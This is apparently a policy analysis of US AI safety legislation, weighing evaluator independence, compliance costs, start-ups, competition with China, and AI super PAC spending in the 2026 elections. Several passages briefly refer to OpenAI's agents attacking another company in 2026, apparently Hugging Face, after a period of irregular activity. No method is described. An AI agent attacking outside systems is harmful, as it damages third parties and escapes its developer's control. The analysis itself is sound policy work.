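California could require AI developers to publish a marked-up copy of every new version of their safety policies, with a list of the important changes. This would take little work, since any word processor can produce the marked-up copy. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its main safety policy, but it did not publish one for the largest revision.

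A marked-up copy would not stop a company from promising less. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking a commitment but not for making a weak one, so a cautious lawyer would advise against committing to precise numbers. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. The law did not prevent this, though competition may explain it better than the law does.

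California's law on training data, AB 2013, has had similar results. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that Anthropic supplied the most detail, while Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services.

These findings support the critics who consider the laws too weak. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security fits SB 53 at least as well. ARI quotes him saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Publication helps by letting journalists and prosecutors compare a company's conduct with what it published, as the Midas Project did, but requiring dangerous models to pass a test would help much more.

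Stricter rules also have to apply early enough to prevent harm. Hashim and colleagues object to the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait, and the 2026 incidents support their objection because OpenAI's agents went from irregular activity to an attack on another company in about two months.

### Can an evaluator be independent of the company that pays it?

The worry about letting developers choose and pay their evaluators is that an evaluator will avoid bad news to keep the client.

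An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this worry in another industry. Factories there had been hiring their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

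So industry money can pay for honest audits if the company doesn't control who gets it. Congress could apply this to the FRONTIER Act by charging each developer a fee and having the government assign the evaluator. The comparison is imperfect because Gujarat had a numerical limit on pollution and instruments to measure it. With AI, two honest evaluators may disagree about what counts as a safe result, so a lenient one is harder to catch.

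Besides payment, shareholdings and job prospects can create conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts own shares in the companies they might assess. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in a company they audit, that auditing firms disclose other financial ties, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and its client. The waiting period matters because the field is so small. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor works for California's Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses these moves, and they don't prove bias, but an evaluator may hesitate to criticise a possible future employer.

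Evaluators' access to a company matters as much as who pays them. The investigators who examined OpenAI's agents could not look into the company's own mistakes, and different funding would not have changed that. A law that gives evaluators a right of access to staff and records would solve that problem even if developers kept paying for the evaluations.

### What would compliance cost?

Public estimates of the cost of complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the federal bills are hard to find, so any figure depends on assumptions. The table gives a rough estimate for SB 53, assuming each employee costs $300,000 a year.

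| Duty for a large developer | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and review the safety framework | 2 employees | $0.6 million |
| Prepare transparency reports for new models | 4 employees | $1.2 million |
| Summarise risks from internal use | 2 employees | $0.6 million |
| Handle incident reports and the whistleblower channel | 3 employees | $0.9 million |
| Outside legal advice | Fixed sum | $0.7 million |
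| **Total** | **11 employees and lawyers** | **$4.0 million** |

That is 0.8% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.02% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion much. It leaves out the cost of testing models because SB 53 prescribes no tests. A developer that had never tested its models would need to spend much more to write a credible plan, but it ought to be testing them anyway.

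The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 called the bill's approach "very light-touch", which is consistent with a low cost estimate. Complying with a second state's law would cost a company less than complying with the first, since it could reuse most of the work.

Estimates for the European Union's AI Act are higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, or up to 17% of a system's total cost. The first figure is only about 0.1% of the smallest covered developer's revenue. The second would come to $51 million for a $300 million frontier project, but that estimate dates from 2021 and was not made with projects of that size in mind. The percentage should fall sharply as projects grow, because a safety plan doesn't get much longer when a company buys ten times as many chips.

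Studies have measured the costs of Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, rather than forecasting them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies finding that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1% and that firms stored 26% less data. Despite the drop in stored data, firms' production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. For a developer that spends $500 million a year, the same increase would be $0.5 million to $3 million. This is only a rough check because the GDPR regulates something quite different, but it suggests that the $4 million estimate is not far too low.

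Disclosure can also expose a company's trade secrets. xAI sued California over AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

Delaying a model's release could cost far more than any of this. If a new model would earn $20 billion a year, holding it back for a month would cost up to $1.7 billion, more than 400 times the yearly paperwork cost in the table. The true loss would usually be smaller, because customers would keep paying for the old model. Still, opponents' argument that AI safety laws are expensive is much stronger against licensing and the power to block models than against requirements to publish a plan, where it is weak.

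### Would the laws hurt start-ups and protect large companies?

SB 53 affects few start-ups, because most don't train frontier models and the expensive duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Anthropic cited the exemption for smaller companies as one reason it supported the law.

Complying with these laws would cost little compared with training a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a single frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. A start-up that can raise $300 million to train a model can raise another $4 million to explain its safety measures. Its main obstacle to competing with OpenAI or Google is the price of computing power.

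The claim is stronger against California's AB 1, because its threshold of $100 million in yearly research spending could cover a company with no revenue. For a company just above that threshold, $4 million would be 4% of its research budget, and AB 1 requires considerably more than SB 53. A good compromise would be to phase in the duties for companies without revenue but require incident reports from the start, since a small laboratory can also lose control of a model.

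Established companies would still gain a small advantage. As a share of revenue, the estimated cost of SB 53 is 40 times as high for the smallest covered developer as for the $20 billion company. Research on the GDPR similarly found that small firms bore most of the cost, while large ones benefited as the market became more concentrated. The usual remedy is to reserve the heaviest duties for the largest firms, as SB 53 and FRONTIER do, but any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues more broadly that high compliance costs encourage companies to get around a law while technically obeying it.

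OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 could support either side. The company may have concluded from the attack that the law was too weak, or it may have seen little harm in making competitors adopt controls that it now had to build anyway. Either way, OpenAI would not have asked for the new duties if it had expected them to be ruinous.

Licensing would probably protect large companies more. An established developer would already know the evaluators, employ specialists in the approval process and have other models to sell during a long review, while a start-up with one model might run out of money. Requiring regulators to meet a short deadline and publicly explain each refusal would reduce this risk without letting dangerous models through.

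### Would the United States fall behind China?

Disclosure alone is unlikely to affect the race with China, because having eleven employees write reports doesn't slow down a company that spends billions on computing power. A rule that makes developers wait might affect it, depending on what they have to wait for.

Suppose a country is 26 weeks ahead of its rival and requires a two-week review of every model. If the review delays only public release, each model comes out two weeks late, so the lead in released models falls to 24 weeks. It stays there because researchers can start on the next model during the review. If the review also delays internal use, and researchers need each model to build the next, the delays add up. At four models a year, the country loses eight weeks of its lead annually and all of it in a little over three years.

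The numbers are invented, but the difference is important. The China argument is weak against a short review before release and much stronger against a review before internal use, which the SAFE AI Act and AB 1 would both require. But the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release, so oversight would also help most at that stage. The obvious way to get most of the benefit is to make reviews fast and let developers keep using a model for low-risk work while evaluators finish.

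Weak safety practices can also slow companies down. In August OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, Fortune (2026) reported. No law required the pause. Safety rules that require companies to protect their models could help the United States keep its lead, because stealing a finished model is the quickest way for a competitor to catch up.

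Chinese companies also face rules. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. But officials care a great deal about political content, and the rules do much less to control research inside a company, so American developers can fairly complain about strict limits on internal use.

Access to advanced chips probably matters more than a safety report. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. A politician whose main worry is China would do more by stopping such shipments than by opposing a law like SB 53.

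## Has the PACs' money changed elections or laws?

The PACs' money made AI a bigger subject in a few races, but it probably decided very few. There is no public evidence that it changed the text of any particular bill. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who narrowly lost a congressional primary to one of the act's co-sponsors. In other races, most of the network's money supported candidates who were already likely to win. Some legislators may still have dropped or softened proposals because they feared the PACs would attack them, but this would be hard to detect.

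### The Manhattan primary

New York's 12th district is so heavily Democratic that the primary on June 23, 2026, in effect decided who would represent it in Congress. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring and had endorsed Micah Lasher, who served with Bores in the State Assembly. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican.

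Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democratic races, spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Counts of the money on his side vary. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put it at more than $18 million, with roughly $12 million from Public First's network. Stan put Public First's share at about $15 million, while Sledge counted $21.3 million from the Leading the Future and Public First networks together, which implies about $13 million from Public First's. On Lasher's side, Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

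Much of the money for Bores came late. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker built on federal and state filings, shows that Think Big had spent $4.1 million by the start of June, while Jobs and Democracy, Public First's super PAC for Democrats, had spent $3.0 million. Jobs and Democracy's total passed Think Big's only on June 19, four days before the vote, and the group then spent about $2.5 million more.

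Think Big's first advertisements attacked the RAISE Act, and later ones attacked Bores's past work at Palantir. The Palantir ads could only work on voters who distrusted tech companies. Those voters might also have distrusted the tech investors paying for the ads, if they learned about the funding.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports stricter regulation, says Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks. Later polls differ on how much he gained. GQR, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 500 likely voters around the start of March and another 500 in mid-May. Bores rose from 11% to 26%, far more than chance would explain. But Hart Research, another Democratic firm, surveyed about 400 voters each time and had him at 19% in March and 21% in May.

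Lasher also rose, from 11% to 23% in GQR's polls and from 14% to 20% in Hart's, while Schlossberg fell in both. Leading the Future wasn't attacking Lasher, so some of Bores's gains, like Lasher's, probably came from voters who had left Schlossberg or been undecided.

Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind.

### Did the attack work?

Leading the Future set out to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost even though his supporters spent at least twice as much as his attackers. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Politico that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". He is not neutral, since his group had asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, but safety groups did lose the race they cared about most.

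The other reading is that the attack made Bores famous and gained the industry nothing. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support after the attack began. The winner had co-sponsored the same law and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to run its strategic futures work, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory".

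One race isn't enough to determine how many votes the advertisements changed. The attack subjected Bores to $8 million in hostile advertising, but it also brought him much more financial support and news coverage. Bloomberg's money and Nadler's endorsement might have been enough for Lasher to win even without the attack.

But Leading the Future also wanted to warn other legislators, and on that aim the second reading is more convincing. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. The group's election-night statement did not mention Bores, which is odd because he was its first target and had just lost. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company on protecting children, jobs or the environment. Hashim and Irwin report that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal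 regulation" of AI companies.

The PACs are still a threat to state legislators who sponsor AI safety bills. Defending Bores cost more than $18 million, and safety groups could not spend that much on every sponsor. An attack on a little-known legislator in a local race might cost a few hundred thousand dollars and draw no national donors to the legislator's defense.

### Which side spent more?

Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future's network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, so the campaign against Bores accounted for 29% of its spending up to then. Sledge's analysis put the network's general election spending at $7.4 million on October 26, a figure that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) repeats. That spending rose to about $10 million by the end, so the network's total for the cycle was probably a little over $30 million.

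Curi reports that safety groups and their individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. Including the donors makes the two totals not quite comparable. But Stan reports that all AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, which would leave well over $40 million for groups other than Leading the Future's. The safety side almost certainly spent more, and a good part of its money also came from people in the AI industry.

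Totals differ because trackers define AI groups differently. Rogelberg reported more than $50 million in late June, while the nonprofit OpenSecrets counted $43.3 million for congressional races, according to a WYSU (2026) story updated in mid-July.

All these totals also miss some spending. In May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and planned to support them through its nonprofit's issue ads. The filings disclose no amounts for these ads. Meta had put $65 million into two committees that the tracker listed as dormant in June. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill might worry about that money even if Meta never spends it.

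### What happened in November?

The table lists several contests that attracted AI money. The figures come from Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), except the higher South Carolina figure, which comes from Stan.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), mostly from Leading the Future's network | Graham lost |
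| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary from You Can Push Back | Rutinel won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary from Public First | Marques lost |
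| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary from Public First | Ricketts won |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Collins lost |

The safety groups' best result was in Colorado, where Rutinel ran on regulating AI and beat Evans. In June, Carson had named the race as one where he would welcome another fight with Leading the Future. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas the same day, so Rutinel might well have won without any help.

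Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have lost her some votes. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) reports that Democrats in North Carolina ran an advertisement attacking Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. The totals in the filings overstate how much such spending helps a candidate, because opponents can use it in attacks.

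Scott Wiener's campaign in San Francisco is the other race with an obvious link to safety bills, since he wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. In the spring, Public First's nonprofit gave $500,000 to a super PAC that spent $621,000 opposing one of his rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti. In October, the nonprofit gave $3 million to a group supporting Wiener directly. His race is a poor test of whether such money changes elections, because he had already represented San Francisco in the state Senate for nearly a decade.

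### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a PAC supports 80 candidates who are certain to win and 20 who each have an even chance. It can expect about 90 of the 100 to win even if its advertisements have no effect.

Fairshake, the crypto industry PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported candidates who lost.

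AI super PACs also had runs of wins and losses. Leading the Future's preferred candidates won its first three House primaries in March, all in Republican seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Two weeks later, AI and crypto groups' preferred candidates often lost in the Illinois Democratic primaries, Fortune (2026) reported. On May 19, all five candidates with AI money from either camp won, including an Oregon congresswoman with 78% of the vote.

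Both camps supported Kevin Hern, the strong favourite in Oklahoma's Senate primary. Public First's Republican affiliate spent $808,000 on him, and Leading the Future's spent $221,000. They can't both have expected him to carry out their AI policy, but both could expect access to a future senator.

A safe seat can still have a close primary, and a PAC can get more for its money there because fewer people vote. Fox News reported that Leading the Future would put $1.5 million into three primaries in reliably Republican districts. President Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates it was backing. The third, Jim Kingston in Georgia, had no such endorsement at that point and won outright, so the money is more likely to have mattered in his race.

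Losing records need the same caution. The side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that White could count, and $74.7 million went to losing candidates. But $64 million of that was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race. Many of the losers were also Republicans, and their party probably hurt them more than their donors did. Democrats won both chambers that year, and most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in close races lost.

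### What does research on campaign money show?

The effect of money on elections is hard to measure, mainly because donors choose whom to support. Money appears to cause victories if donors give to likely winners, and defeats if they give to candidates in trouble.

The economist Steven Levitt tried to get around this in 1994 by studying rematches between the same two House candidates, whose personal qualities stayed roughly the same from one race to the next. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, changed a candidate's vote share by at most about a third of a percentage point. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in general elections. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where voters can't simply choose their own party.

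These findings suggest that AI super PACs were right to spend most of their money on primaries. But the studies cover typical campaigns and can't show what effect $8 million had in one Manhattan district, especially when the other side spent more.

Super PACs have looked ineffective before. After the 2012 elections, The Washington Post found that record outside spending had no discernible effect on most contests, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A spokesman for the conservative Crossroads groups told the Center for Public Integrity that such spending had kept the presidential race "close and winnable". Any losing PAC can make that claim, and it can't be checked without a comparable race that lacked the spending.

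Crypto spending in Ohio offers a rough comparison. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown lost in 2024. In 2026, a better year for Democrats, the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to stop him from returning, and he won, so its claim to have ended his career in 2024 now looks doubtful. Even if the claim was false, Fairshake may have got what it wanted in the meantime, because legislators who believed it had a reason to support crypto bills.

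Money can also help a donor get meetings with officials. Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask congressional offices for meetings and tell a randomly chosen subset that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when their offices were told this. A politician who has just benefited from $500,000 of a super PAC's advertising also knows which group helped.

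### Did any bill change because of the money?

The RAISE Act is the most plausible case of the PACs' money changing a law, because Hochul removed its release ban a few weeks after Leading the Future attacked its sponsor. But ordinary lobbyists had been asking for similar changes, and legislators had cut the bill's audit requirement two months before Leading the Future existed.

No legislator has publicly admitted to weakening or abandoning an AI bill because of a PAC. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, kept criticising AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won in June, Axios reported. The White House, rather than a PAC, had pressured him to drop an AI transparency bill.

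These accounts come from politicians who opposed the industry and are proud of it. A legislator who quietly decided against sponsoring a bill would have no reason to announce it. Still, legislation elsewhere since November 2025 suggests that the threat did not make legislators much more cautious. Illinois enacted the audits that New York had dropped, and California's December bills go much further than SB 53.

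Safety groups' claims about their own influence are just as hard to verify. Carson told Politico that pressure from Public First's super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. But OpenAI's staff were also angry about Leading the Future around the same time, and the company had more reason to worry about losing researchers than about advertisements in a House primary.

Money given to the president may matter more than the PACs' spending on Congress. AI industry sources contributed $42 million to Trump during the 2026 cycle, according to Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, and the Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's earlier spending on him brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. His executive order against state AI laws fits that argument. But his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit a release, so the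 money did not protect every AI company from regulation.

### What do voters want?

Americans are wary of AI, but the available polls show little about which laws they want. Rogelberg reports that 57% of voters in a March 2026 NBC News poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building data centres in their own areas. Neither poll shows whether voters would prefer a disclosure law like SB 53 or a licence requirement like the MONITOR Act's. Hashim and Irwin are probably right that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation", but "regulation" could mean either kind of law.

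Voters also cared more about many other issues. Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th of 39. A PAC has more room to influence politicians on an issue like this, since few voters will punish them for giving in. Both surveys came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack probably raised AI's rank, though Smith writes that AI was still rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

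Candidates' own advertising also suggests that the subject had become useful to them. Tech Oversight Project found Democrats and their allies running advertisements about "tech accountability" in 136 federal and gubernatorial races in 2026. It had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so this is a real change. But many of the 2026 advertisements were about electricity bills, data centres or billionaires, and a candidate who won with one has not promised to vote for any frontier safety bill.

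### Why did preemption lose ground?

The federal bills changed most in how they treat state laws. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a broad override of state laws in June 2026, but Trahan's November revision and the December draft of the SAFE AI Act both leave stronger state laws in place. Public First wanted this outcome and Leading the Future did not, but that alone does not show that the safety groups' money caused it.

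Both networks spent money on sponsors of these bills. Leading the Future's Republican affiliate reported spending $260,000 to support Obernolte in late May, about ten days before he released the draft. Public First's Republican affiliate spent more than $800,000 supporting Celeste Maloy before her June primary in Utah, and she later became the only Republican to sign on to the SAFE AI Act outline.

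Obernolte had been looking for a Democrat to support preemption for months, so he can't have gotten the idea from the money. Maloy's case is harder to judge because she announced the bill after receiving the help, but Public First may have chosen her for views she already held. If the Obernolte spending is suspicious, the Maloy spending deserves at least as much scrutiny because it was three times as large.

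Other events explain the change better. Obernolte and Trahan had already narrowed the override in July, after broad objections to their draft. The summer's security incidents then made it harder to argue against state regulation. In November Democrats won both chambers, which gave Trahan less reason to offer preemption in exchange for Republican support. The PACs could claim credit for the election's effect only if they had helped Democrats win, and Sledge found that just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.
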